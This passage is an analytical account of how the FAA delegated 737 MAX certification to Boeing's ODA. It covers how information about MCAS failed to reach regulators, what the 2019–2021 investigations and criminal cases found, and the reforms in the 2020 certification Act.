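The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the program went on. In late 2013, it had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans, or about a third. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91 plans, or 87 percent, and by March 2017 it had delegated all 91. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), which had warned about the ODA in 2011, set out this history in a timeline for Congress and the Secretary of Transportation.

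The counts are a rough measure, because a plan can cover anything from a minor fitting to the flight controls, and the FAA can delegate most of a plan but retain approval of an important document in it. The FAA did this with the two plans that covered MCAS. One plan covered the stabilizer and related controls, and the other covered the autopilot and the flight control computer, which ran the MCAS software. For each plan, the FAA initially retained approval of the system safety analysis, the document in which Boeing had to show that failures would not endanger the aircraft.

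Boeing submitted the stabilizer analysis in November 2016. The FAA accepted it in December and delegated its approval to Boeing's ODA. In January 2017 Boeing sent a new version of its safety analysis of the flight control computer. The FAA stamped it "rejected" because some information needed correcting, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing, which left Boeing to check its own corrections. This may have been sensible if the corrections were small, since a regulator with limited staff can't check everything. The FAA certified the plane in March.

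Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency had at first kept oversight of MCAS because it was "a new device on an amended type certificate". According to Aviation Week's *FAA Had 737 MCAS Oversight; Delegated It To Boeing*, he said the FAA delegated that oversight once it was confident that Boeing had the expertise. But the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment told investigators that when he recommended the delegation, he did not know that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful.

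This complicates the argument that delegation caused the failure. The FAA still held the stabilizer analysis for almost nine months after the redesign, so its own engineer was responsible for judging MCAS. He could have insisted on keeping the analysis, but he lacked the information that would have given him a reason to. Retaining an item helps only if the FAA's engineer has an accurate description of the system. Delegating the approval still made the FAA less likely to discover the mistake itself, because Boeing no longer had to share the details with the agency's engineers.

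### What Boeing's unit members knew

The ten-second result was one of four matters that Boeing's authorized representatives knew about and the FAA did not fully know about. Another was what to call MCAS. In May 2013, a group of Boeing employees discussed the cost of introducing a new name. An entry in the company's tracking database contained a complaint that "every new buzzword" meant changes to manuals, training and maintenance, and a recommendation to look into dropping the name and covering the system under "revised speed trim". Speed trim was an existing 737 function that also moved the stabilizer automatically.

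A June 7 email summarizing the discussion warned that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. It asked an authorized representative who worked on automatic flight systems whether this was acceptable, and the representative said it was.

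Boeing answered this criticism in a letter to the House Committee in September 2020. It wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, by name and as a "new" system, and that the team had considered dropping the name but decided to keep it. The Committee's staff agree that Boeing did not conceal that MCAS existed, that some of its communications called it new, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But they reply that the authorized representative and the team's manager seem to have accepted the whole plan, including describing MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim.

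Boeing's letter is a good answer to the charge that it hid MCAS, but not to the charge that it played down the system's importance. The employees had written that they were doing so to avoid extra certification work and training. How they described MCAS mattered because the FAA gives unfamiliar systems more attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unusual certification question. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The review team thought one would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

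It is hard to say what the authorized representative should have reported. The FAA already knew that MCAS existed, and the description was accurate but incomplete. Someone acting for the FAA might still have objected to a plan whose stated purpose was to reduce the FAA's scrutiny. But agreeing to the plan was not a compliance finding, and the representative may have seen it as a question about wording.

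Boeing's engineers also discussed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated activation before certification. In December 2015 an authorized representative asked by email whether MCAS left them "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or somehow checked the sensor's reading. On June 13, 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same representative saw in the flight data that the system was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended that Boeing formally track the problem.

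Two days later an advisor to Boeing's authorized representatives asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue or a certification issue. He was told that they were not a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which describes the accidents fairly well.

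At a Boeing meeting about the problem on June 22, participants agreed to make MCAS activate at a higher angle of attack, which they called an easy fix, and saw no need for more flight tests. They also discussed false sensor readings, concluding that other systems would react too and that MCAS's effect would be small in comparison. Boeing later told the House Committee that its experts and pilots had judged that a crew could manage repeated activations with well-understood techniques. In a December 2018 presentation to the FAA, Boeing said they had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one, and acknowledged that this reasoning was not in the formal certification documents.

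The representative raised the right concern twice and got an answer from people who probably knew the system better, so it would be unfair to call this negligence. But no one outside Boeing who might have disagreed received the answer. The House Committee found that Boeing and the representative did not tell the FAA about the concern because no specific rule required them to. Under the older system, a designated engineering representative could have phoned an FAA engineer about it, though he might not have done so.

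The last of the four matters, which came after certification, involved the AOA Disagree alert, a message that appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on the 737 since 2006, and the MAX was supposed to have it. In 2015 Boeing found that the alert could appear together with a flag for invalid sensor data, which should not happen. Its software supplier, then called Rockwell Collins, fixed this in a way that made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this side effect. Fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

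Boeing discovered the missing alert in August 2017, three months after airlines had begun flying the MAX. An internal review by staff including pilots and systems engineers concluded that the aircraft was safe without the alert and that the repair could wait for a software update in 2020. An authorized representative agreed. In October one employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin telling them what they might be missing. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. The company kept delivering the aircraft and told neither the airlines nor the FAA about the problem. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with alerts that did not work. A manual it produced for Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working.

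Elwell told the House Committee in July 2019 that the FAA's safety regulations did not require the alert, but that every MAX had to have a working one because it was part of the approved design. This requirement governed how Boeing built the aircraft, and it does not settle whether the authorized representative personally had to report the fault. But Boeing could presumably have complied only by fixing the alert before delivery or by asking the FAA to approve a different design, and the FAA would have learned of the problem from such a request.

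An FAA review board agreed with Boeing in early 2019 that the missing alert did not create an unsafe condition. That is reasonable for the alert alone, which does not tell pilots to do anything specific. But the sensor that Lion Air's mechanics installed the day before the crash was off by 21 degrees, and Indonesian investigators thought a working alert could have led the crew of the aircraft's previous flight, and then the mechanics, to the fault.

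### What each FAA office knew

FAA test pilots knew about the redesign in 2016 because they flew the aircraft with it. Boeing had planned to communicate the change to the FAA partly through sessions for pilots from both organizations, first in an engineering simulator and then in the air. But the test pilots were responsible for judging how the aircraft handled, while certification engineers were responsible for deciding whether Boeing had properly analyzed the failure of a sensor.

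Key certification engineers told investigators that they had not known MCAS had been expanded. In early briefings, Boeing had described MCAS briefly, as a modification of speed trim that would rarely activate, and the safety documents the engineers received did not describe the expanded system. Their own colleagues had some of the information they needed. The inspector general, in a passage quoted by Insurance Journal (2020), blamed a lack of "consistent and transparent communication" both between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA. FAA staff spent 110,000 hours on the aircraft and flew or supported 297 test flights, according to agency figures quoted by the Bend Bulletin, but this work could not help an engineer who did not know which system had changed.

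A third group at the FAA, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, was responsible for pilot training. In July 2014, Mark Forkner, a senior technical pilot at Boeing, and a colleague gave Southwest a training presentation with two slides about MCAS. But on March 30, 2016, a few hours after Boeing's leaders approved the redesign, Forkner emailed an official in the evaluation group's Seattle office, asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

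The official agreed, believing that MCAS still worked as Boeing had first designed it. But Boeing had just extended MCAS to lower speeds, so Forkner's description was already out of date. The House Committee could not establish whether he knew this when he wrote it. Teal and Leverkuhn thought somebody should have told him but were not certain that anyone had. The decision might have been defensible for the original version of MCAS. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later told Congress that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft rather than teach them about every system, and a short manual does have some advantages. In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables comparing the MAX with the older 737.

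Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's first bulletin to them, on November 6, 2018, warned that a faulty sensor could cause the nose to pitch down but did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive the next day. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on November 10. The FAA began a detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, and several of its certification engineers said this was the first time they had been shown fully how the system worked. A draft report from that review, dated February 8, identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the certification rules.

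## What the investigations of 2018 to 2021 found about delegation

By February 2021, seven official bodies had reported on the 737 MAX, one of them twice. They largely agreed on what was wrong with MCAS and how little the FAA had understood it, but disagreed on how much delegation was to blame, partly because they had different jobs and saw different documents.

### The first inquiries, in 2019

The National Transportation Safety Board, which was helping the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It was concerned with how Boeing had assumed pilots would behave. It wanted the FAA to make Boeing redo its safety assessments, considering all the alarms that one fault can set off. It also wanted the FAA to develop better ways of checking such assumptions for every airliner. None of the recommendations concerned delegation, but the board had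 chosen a narrow subject, so this doesn't mean it approved of delegation. Still, its advice would have been just as necessary if FAA engineers had made every finding themselves.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reported on October 11. Ali Bahrami, who had co-chaired the 2012 committee that wanted more delegation, set up this international team after becoming the FAA's head of aviation safety. None of its FAA members had worked on the MAX's certification. The team met for four weeks in all and spent two weeks reviewing certification documents that Boeing held. Its members could make recommendations without reaching a consensus.

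The team noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and thought that even extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA stayed involved and supervised it properly. It found that on the MAX, the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA had also let Boeing's ODA accept many of the certification plans, in addition to making findings under them. This did not appear to the team to be common practice, though it had not studied other companies exhaustively.

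Indonesia's transportation safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report on the Lion Air crash two weeks later. The report, which was meant to prevent another accident rather than assign blame, listed nine contributing factors. Some had little to do with certification, such as a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly and the previous crew's failure to record how they had regained control. The investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong, and that these assumptions had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. They recommended that the FAA review how it decides what to delegate and how it learns about design changes. But the KNKT was investigating a crash, and it did not examine in depth how Boeing's ODA worked.

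### The inquiries in Washington

The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process reported in January 2020 and was the most favorable to the existing system. Over six months, its members interviewed FAA staff, a large panel of Boeing engineers and test pilots, trade associations and unions. They agreed that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating, with some improvements. Their mandate was to collect information and "not find fault". This probably helped people speak freely, but it also meant that nobody checked their accounts against Boeing's internal emails.

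One of the panel's findings shows the weakness of this approach. The panel asked nearly everyone whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new type certificate instead of amending the old one, and reports that every expert answered no. Yet the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the FAA had excused Boeing from installing a modern crew alerting system on the MAX. These systems, common on newly certified aircraft since 1982, help pilots decide which of several alarms to deal with first. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that adding one to a 737 would be impractical and too expensive. Boeing would have found that argument much harder to make about a new design, and the Committee's staff thought the system might have reduced confusion in the cockpits of both planes that crashed.

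The Department of Transportation's inspector general published the first of his two reports in the summer of 2020. It was a timeline, the source of the figures on how many certification plans the FAA had delegated by each date, and it made no recommendations. (The Special Committee counted 35 of 93 plans as delegated at the start, where the inspector general counted 28 of 87. Either way, the FAA began by keeping most of them.)

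The House Committee reported in September 2020, with the harshest findings and the most evidence. Over 18 months, its investigators held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews, heard from whistleblowers, and collected roughly 600,000 pages of documents from sources that included Boeing, airlines and the FAA. The staff concluded that the FAA had delegated too much, that this had eroded its ability to oversee Boeing, and that the arrangement had "inherent conflicts of interest". They documented the four cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives kept important information from the FAA or failed to pass it on, but accepted that not all of these broke a rule.

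The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote this report for two Democratic chairmen, and it does not speak for the whole committee. Its language is often accusatory ("inconceivable and inexcusable"), and a good deal of it has little to do with delegation. For example, it discusses exhausted workers in the 737 factory, though the staff found no evidence linking the factory's problems to either crash. But the staff published many of the emails and slides they relied on, so readers can use that evidence to dispute the report's conclusions, as this section sometimes does.

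The Republican majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee published a report in December 2020 on an investigation that began with FAA whistleblowers and covered much more than Boeing. The finding most relevant to the MAX concerned simulator tests, held after the crashes, that were meant to measure how quickly pilots respond to a runaway stabilizer. The staff concluded that Boeing officials had coached the test pilots beforehand, with FAA officials present, and that both organizations had wanted the result to confirm the old assumption about reaction times. The FAA replied that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations. The account is one-sided, partly because the staff relied heavily on whistleblowers and partly because, they said, the FAA withheld documents and witnesses. If the account is accurate, the test was not independent even though FAA staff were present.

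In February 2021 the inspector general published his second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*. He found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had let the FAA seriously misunderstand MCAS. He also found that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make its members adequately independent, and that the FAA still had no risk-based way of overseeing the ODA, more than five years after his office had criticized the same gap. The FAA agreed to all 14 of his recommendations. His view lies between the House staff's and the Special Committee's. His office had been auditing the ODA program for a decade, so he was better placed than most to tell a long-standing weakness from a mistake on one aircraft.

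### Twenty-four engineers

The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives the clearest figures on supervision. Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it, the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), had 45, of whom 24 were engineers (18 working-level and six senior). That is about one FAA engineer for every 60 people in the ODA. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and some of them were new engineers with little experience of airworthiness work.

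The ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Only about 1,000 of Boeing's unit members worked in engineering. The FAA office was supposed to oversee a system, not each person in it, and it could call on specialists elsewhere in the agency. The review team wrote only that staffing "may" have been insufficient, because it could not establish how experienced the 18 working-level engineers were.

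More worrying, the same engineers both reviewed the items that the FAA had retained and audited Boeing's ODA. The two jobs competed for their time, which gives an office a reason to delegate even when it has doubts about the company. The review team therefore recommended that the FAA have enough experienced staff that it would never have to delegate an item because of a shortage.

### What Boeing's unit members reported

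In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA about undue pressure. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39 percent, or about 200, said they had experienced such pressure, and 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. When asked about the 39 percent at a hearing, Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out that 97 percent understood the process for reporting pressure, though understanding the process does little to help people who are afraid to use it.

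Accounts differ on what the 39 percent reported. The House staff wrote that this group "believed they had experienced undue pressure", but in the next sentence described the repeated cases as ones where people "perceived potential undue pressure". Business Insider, summarizing a Wall Street Journal article, also used "potential", but gave the share of engineers who felt pressure as 29 percent, apparently from a different reading of the same results.

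Boeing's slides, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2019) printed in a hearing record, help explain the confusion. On one slide, Boeing contrasted "Management Intent" with "AR Perception" (an AR is an authorized representative) and noted that people had different views of what counted. Boeing was planning to write a better definition, so the respondents presumably used their own. The safest reading is that about two in five had been in a situation they thought might be improper.

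The survey has other weaknesses. It covered Boeing's commercial ODA as a whole, not just the people working on the MAX. If the unit was about as large in 2016 as it was later, only about a third of its members responded, and those who had felt pressure may have been more willing to respond. The percentages also don't show whether anyone gave in, because a member who resisted an impatient manager and one who signed against her better judgment would both be counted in the 39 percent.

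Boeing's explanation of the results is more useful than the results themselves. The respondents had mentioned workload, schedules, and the "dual role" of unit members who were also technical experts for the company. Boeing elaborated on the dual role, saying that it relied on its most senior engineers to develop cheaper ways of showing compliance and that many of them were also authorized representatives. According to one slide, conflict can arise when they "are asked to develop and then approve applicant's proposals". Joan would be in this position if she wrote the test report on the fuel pump and also decided whether to accept it. Even if nobody threatened her, she could misjudge the report because she liked her own work.

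Boeing sensibly suggested that managers could assign someone else to develop the showing of compliance, or consider having unit members report to someone outside the aircraft program. The company also drafted a broad definition of undue pressure, which included giving a unit member too little time and "shopping" for one who would agree with management. But it expected to finish revising its reporting procedure in the second quarter of 2017, after the FAA had certified the MAX in March.

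Between August 2016 and January 2017, the FAA also interviewed about 50 of Boeing's authorized representatives about undue pressure. According to Boeing's slides, the FAA found no instance that the company had failed to address. The Joint Authorities Technical Review mentions FAA interviews, possibly different ones, that did lead to a formal finding and a corrective action. Still, the contrast between the FAA's apparently reassuring interviews and Boeing's own survey from the same months suggests that a regulator can't learn much about pressure simply by asking the people under it.

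Interviews would also miss much of the pressure on the MAX, because nobody aimed it at anyone in particular. The program's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, told the House investigators that it was an "excitement generator", and that one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". After the first flight, Boeing gave Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock to thank him for keeping to the schedule. None of this was improper, and any large engineering project has deadlines. But an authorized representative who worked on the MAX would have known how much a late objection would disrupt the schedule.

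### What the FAA's own staff reported

The FAA's safety organization also surveyed its employees. According to a draft report from February 2020, 49 percent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 percent believed that it delegated too much certification work to industry. Fear of retribution was cited by 34 percent as one reason employees don't report safety problems.

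Only about a quarter of employees replied (1,814 of 7,147), and unhappy employees may well have been more likely to. Many of the organization's staff oversee airlines, pilots or mechanics and have no direct experience of aircraft certification. The survey also came after two crashes and a year of bad publicity. So the 43 percent measures morale more than whether the FAA delegated too much.

Even with these caveats, the figure on retribution is more interesting. It is similar to the 29 percent at Boeing, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the questions were different. These employees had government salaries and civil-service protections, yet many still thought raising a safety problem was risky. Moving a decision from a company to a regulator removes one source of pressure, but the regulator's employees can still face pressure from their own managers.

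### Was delegation the cause?

The inquiries offer four main explanations for why the FAA certified a dangerous design: delegation itself, weak supervision, poor communication, and wrong assumptions about pilots that the FAA shared with Boeing. These explanations overlap, but they imply different remedies. The FAA should take work back if delegation was the cause, but doing so would have changed very little if the cause was the shared assumptions.

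The case against delegation rests mainly on the four reporting episodes and the survey. Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA had information the agency needed, and it stayed inside the company. This is strong evidence that the arrangement worked badly, but weaker evidence that delegation caused the approval of MCAS, because the FAA still held the main safety analysis for months after the 2016 redesign. The agency also made some poor decisions it had never delegated, including one on crew alerting.

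A 787 case shows that retaining an item guarantees less than it seems to. On February 22, 2019, BASOO rejected Boeing's analysis of whether lightning could ignite the aircraft's fuel tanks, because Boeing had left some features out when adding up the risk. Boeing appealed three days later, and on March 1 the office accepted its position. Both letters are in the hearing record of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose staff view this as a case of FAA managers overruling their own experts. The FAA's stated reason was that Boeing's reading fit the wording of the agency's earlier guidance, which it had applied consistently since the first 787. That may be right, but the FAA gave up a technical objection within a week, and even the original rejection had left approval of the corrected analysis to Boeing's unit members.

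Weak supervision made things worse. An office with more experienced engineers would have had more chances to ask how MCAS worked. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first, since the FAA delegated partly because it was short of people. Weak supervision also doesn't explain why FAA staff didn't find the problem in the 110,000 hours they spent on the MAX.

Poor communication fits the record better than excessive delegation does. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's description of MCAS was spread over several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the older 737, and that none explained the system straightforwardly. Boeing sent the FAA a summary of its hazard assessment, but the details, including important assumptions, stayed in internal coordination sheets. The summary arrived only when the aircraft was about to begin its official flight tests,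 which the team considered much too late for the FAA to influence the design. If the FAA had retained every MCAS item instead of delegating any, its engineers would still have received the same summary just as late.

In an FAA memo of May 2015, also in the hearing record, the agency's training specialists in Seattle doubted that Level B training, which needs no flight simulator, would be enough for pilots moving to the MAX. They had been telling Boeing this for two years. These specialists were government employees with full authority over the decision, but they were worried about the wrong systems. The memo lists the new and changed systems that concerned them, from the spoilers on the wings to the cockpit displays, but it does not list MCAS, which Boeing had been working on since at least 2012.

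The rules for Boeing's ODA made this kind of ignorance more likely. A unit member with a problem had to try to solve it inside the ODA first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only on technical matters, and only to understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. Afterwards the unit member had to summarize the conversation for the ODA. A vague worry about a single sensor could hardly have met those conditions. The communication failure therefore came partly from the way the FAA and Boeing had chosen to organize delegation, and they could have organized it differently.

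The last explanation, the assumptions about pilots, is the hardest for critics of delegation to deal with, because the four-second reaction time came from FAA guidance. The review team found several FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, or in some cases minutes, to recognize and respond to a malfunction. It also found a NASA study in which airline pilots reacted much more slowly than the guidance assumed, even to events they expected. The FAA therefore had evidence against its own guidance and had not acted on it.

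According to a Boeing coordination sheet dated March 30, 2016, the day the program's leaders approved the more powerful MCAS, the company had tried an unwanted low-speed activation at full strength in a simulator and rated it "Minor". The House staff wrote that Boeing "failed to reevaluate the system" after the redesign, but the sheet shows that Boeing did look again, at least briefly, and saw little danger. The rating is easy to understand if the pilots in the simulator faced only a moving stabilizer, without the false readings and alarms that a broken sensor produces. An FAA engineer who accepted the agency's guidance might well have agreed with the rating.

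The FAA's behavior after the Lion Air crash supports this reading. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA itself, rather than members of the Boeing unit, decided to leave the aircraft flying while Boeing worked on new software. It relied on an emergency directive with instructions for pilots on how to respond. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months after that estimate.

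Of the four, the shared assumptions probably did the most to make MCAS look safe. Delegation reduced the chance that anyone would correct them. The best evidence that some pilots needed more than four seconds was the ten-second simulator result, which Boeing's authorized representatives did not pass on. If one of them had, an FAA engineer might have asked for a second sensor, or might have dismissed one slow pilot as an outlier, as Boeing seems to have done. This charge is more modest than the House staff's but still serious, because the reason to have a second organization check a design is that it may notice what the first one missed.

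### Compliance with the rules

Several inquiries found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules. The Special Committee treated this as part of the case that the system basically worked, while the House staff thought that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were "clear evidence" that the system was fundamentally flawed.

The House staff have the better argument, but the finding that the MAX complied with the rules is less solid than either side suggests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed aircraft. It was less sure that the MAX met all the design rules, and it recommended that the FAA look again at three of them, on the autopilot, the flight manual and behavior in a stall. The team could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall protection system. If they did, FAA guidance would have discouraged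 a system that a single failure could trigger.

The team also questioned how Boeing had calculated the risk. For a failure in the "hazardous" category, the probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be in the relevant, unusual part of its flying range at the time, which it took to be 1 in 1,000. With that factor included, a system that failed once in 10,000 times would meet the target:

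1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

The review team said this was not the standard approach in the industry. It thought the guidance that supplied the factor of 1,000 was meant for choosing which flight tests to do, not for working out how reliable a system had to be. The FAA accepted the analysis anyway, and in practice a design counts as compliant when the FAA or its delegate accepts that it complies.

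This matters for delegation because a unit member's formal task is to find compliance. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote in his covering letter that as systems become more complex, the rules will not anticipate every situation, so an aircraft can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe. A unit member, or an FAA engineer with the same checklist, could therefore have signed off on MCAS in good faith. The rules also covered when to report a problem in much less detail than when to sign, which helps explain why the House staff could describe serious failures to report problems and find so few violations.

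### The criminal cases

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about MCAS, and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the families of the victims, and $243.6 million to the government as a penalty. In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. They said that the misconduct was not pervasive at the company and that senior management had not facilitated it.

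Only one person has stood trial. In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The strongest evidence against him was a November 2016 message to a colleague, in which he described MCAS running at low speed in a simulator and wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that from then on he knew MCAS had been changed and kept this from the FAA. His lawyers replied that he had been describing a faulty simulator, that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign, and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two of the six counts. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of the other four, all for wire fraud, after less than two hours.

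The case against Boeing lasted much longer. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance program, and that July the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would avoid prosecution and commit about $1.1 billion, including further money for the families and for its compliance work. O'Connor dismissed the case in November at the government's request, writing that he did not think this was in the public interest but that he had little power to refuse. Some of the families turned to an appeals court.

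Boeing admitted that its technical pilots had committed fraud, and a jury then acquitted the only one whom prosecutors put on trial. The two outcomes are logically consistent, because the charges were different and an acquittal means only that the jury had a reasonable doubt. But the acquittal suggests that the settlement's account of two dishonest employees in an otherwise sound company was too convenient. Information about MCAS was scattered among engineers, test pilots, managers and unit members, and quite possibly no one person had both the knowledge and the intent needed to be guilty of a crime.

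The prosecutions are also poor evidence about delegation. Forkner dealt on Boeing's behalf with FAA officials who had kept the training decision for themselves, and he could have misled them in the same way if the ODA had never existed. Prosecutors charged none of the authorized representatives in the four reporting episodes. It is hard to see what the charge would have been, since in most cases no specific rule required them to tell the FAA what they knew.

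## The reforms since 2020 and how they have worked

Boeing's authorized representatives mostly broke no rule when they kept what they knew about MCAS inside the company. In December 2020, the U.S. Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020), which gave companies a duty to disclose. The Act also gave the FAA a say in who joins a company's unit and made it illegal for managers to interfere with unit members, but it did not change who pays those members.

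### What a company must tell the FAA

Under the Act, a company that applies for or holds an airliner's type certificate must give the FAA its "safety critical information", even about work that the agency has delegated. This covers any system that can change the aircraft's path without a pilot's command, any failure that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling problem that would break the rules without software, such as MCAS, to correct it. The company must also report new information, or a design change, that would materially alter what it has submitted.

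If this had been the law in 2016, Boeing would have had to send the FAA the details of the MCAS redesign, which some FAA staff instead learned about in a cockpit. It is less clear whether Boeing would have had to disclose the ten-second simulator result. The result bore directly on how dangerous a failure would be, but Boeing had kept its hazard rating after seeing it, so the company could have argued that the result changed nothing.

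Congress wrote several provisions in response to particular episodes. FAA engineers had to piece together information about MCAS from scattered documents, so Congress told the agency to make companies list all known changes to an existing design in a single document at the start. Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to speed trim and later made it much stronger, so the FAA must now reassess at several milestones whether a changing system has become "novel or unusual". Because Mark Forkner persuaded an FAA official to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, manuals must now describe any system that acts on the controls by itself and tell pilots what to do if it fails.

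A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. It could be hard to prove that a company acted knowingly. In the MAX case, the program's leaders said they had never heard of the ten-second result, and the engineers who knew about it seem not to have thought it worth reporting.

### Who joins the unit, and whom they can call

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve every new unit member at companies that design aircraft, engines or propellers. It has 30 days to decide, sets minimum qualifications, and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress also barred the agency from handing these approvals back to the companies. The FAA had 18 months to check the qualifications of existing unit members at airliner makers.

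This restores part of what the FAA gave up in 2009. But the company still picks the candidates and may resubmit someone the FAA has rejected. The FAA also learns much less from an application form than its engineers once did from watching trainees at work.

Congress dealt more directly with the lack of communication between Boeing's engineers and the FAA. Neither the company nor the agency may now forbid a unit member to contact FAA staff or ask their advice. Including the agency made sense because FAA managers had reportedly discouraged such calls at General Electric. The FAA must also assign advisors to the unit members who make compliance findings at manufacturers of large airliners and their engines, much as it did for designated engineering representatives.

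The engineer who asked in 2015 whether MCAS depended on a single sensor could now take the question to an FAA advisor. But the law doesn't require him to, and he might still drop the question if a colleague reassured him.

Advisors also need time. Congress authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical staff, though the authorization did not itself provide the money. The yearly amount is about 1.5 percent of the $1.8 billion Dan Elwell thought the FAA would need to take over the delegated work. Congress also required the FAA to audit each company's unit at least once every seven years, less often than the audits every two years the Special Committee had described.

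The Act also deleted an instruction that Congress had given the FAA in a law signed on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash. That law told the FAA to fully delegate every function in a company's approved manual, unless an inspection or investigation later gave it a safety reason not to.

### Delegating the critical findings

If a feature of an airliner could cause a hazardous or catastrophic failure, the FAA must now check the assumptions about human behavior behind a compliance finding or safety assessment before it can delegate the finding or the review of the assessment. On the MAX, the crucial assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. Routine tasks are exempt.

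This limit might not have stopped MCAS by itself. Boeing's "hazardous" rating for a wind-up turn would have triggered the rule, but the four-second assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and an agency will usually approve an assumption that follows its own guidance.

Congress seems to have recognized this problem. It ordered an expert review of what the FAA and manufacturers assume about pilots, including how pilots cope when several alarms go off at once. Once the FAA issues regulations based on the review, companies must support their assumed pilot response times with test data, analysis or another technical method. Given how much those assumptions mattered on the MAX, this may be the most valuable reform in the Act, although it has little to do with delegation.

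The Act also deals with pressure inside the FAA. In 2019 the agency's Boeing office dropped its objection to a 787 fuel-tank analysis a week after raising it. Both the company and the FAA staff involved can now appeal such a decision. The agency's head of aviation safety must give written reasons, and senior officials must disclose any private contact with the company during the appeal. FAA employees may not receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, and FAA supervisors may not oversee a company they worked for in the past year.

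Congress has already relaxed one of the Act's requirements. The Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 that lacked a modern crew alerting system, which the FAA had excused Boeing from installing on the MAX. When the MAX 7 and MAX 10 were clearly going to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, which Boeing also had to offer for MAX aircraft already flying. The compromise is defensible, since pilots may benefit from having the same cockpit across all versions, but Congress waived the deadline for these models as soon as enforcing it threatened to be expensive.

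### The ban on interference

It is now illegal for a supervisor at an airliner maker to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and a supervisor who does so can be personally liable for a civil penalty. The older regulation made the company responsible for preventing interference.

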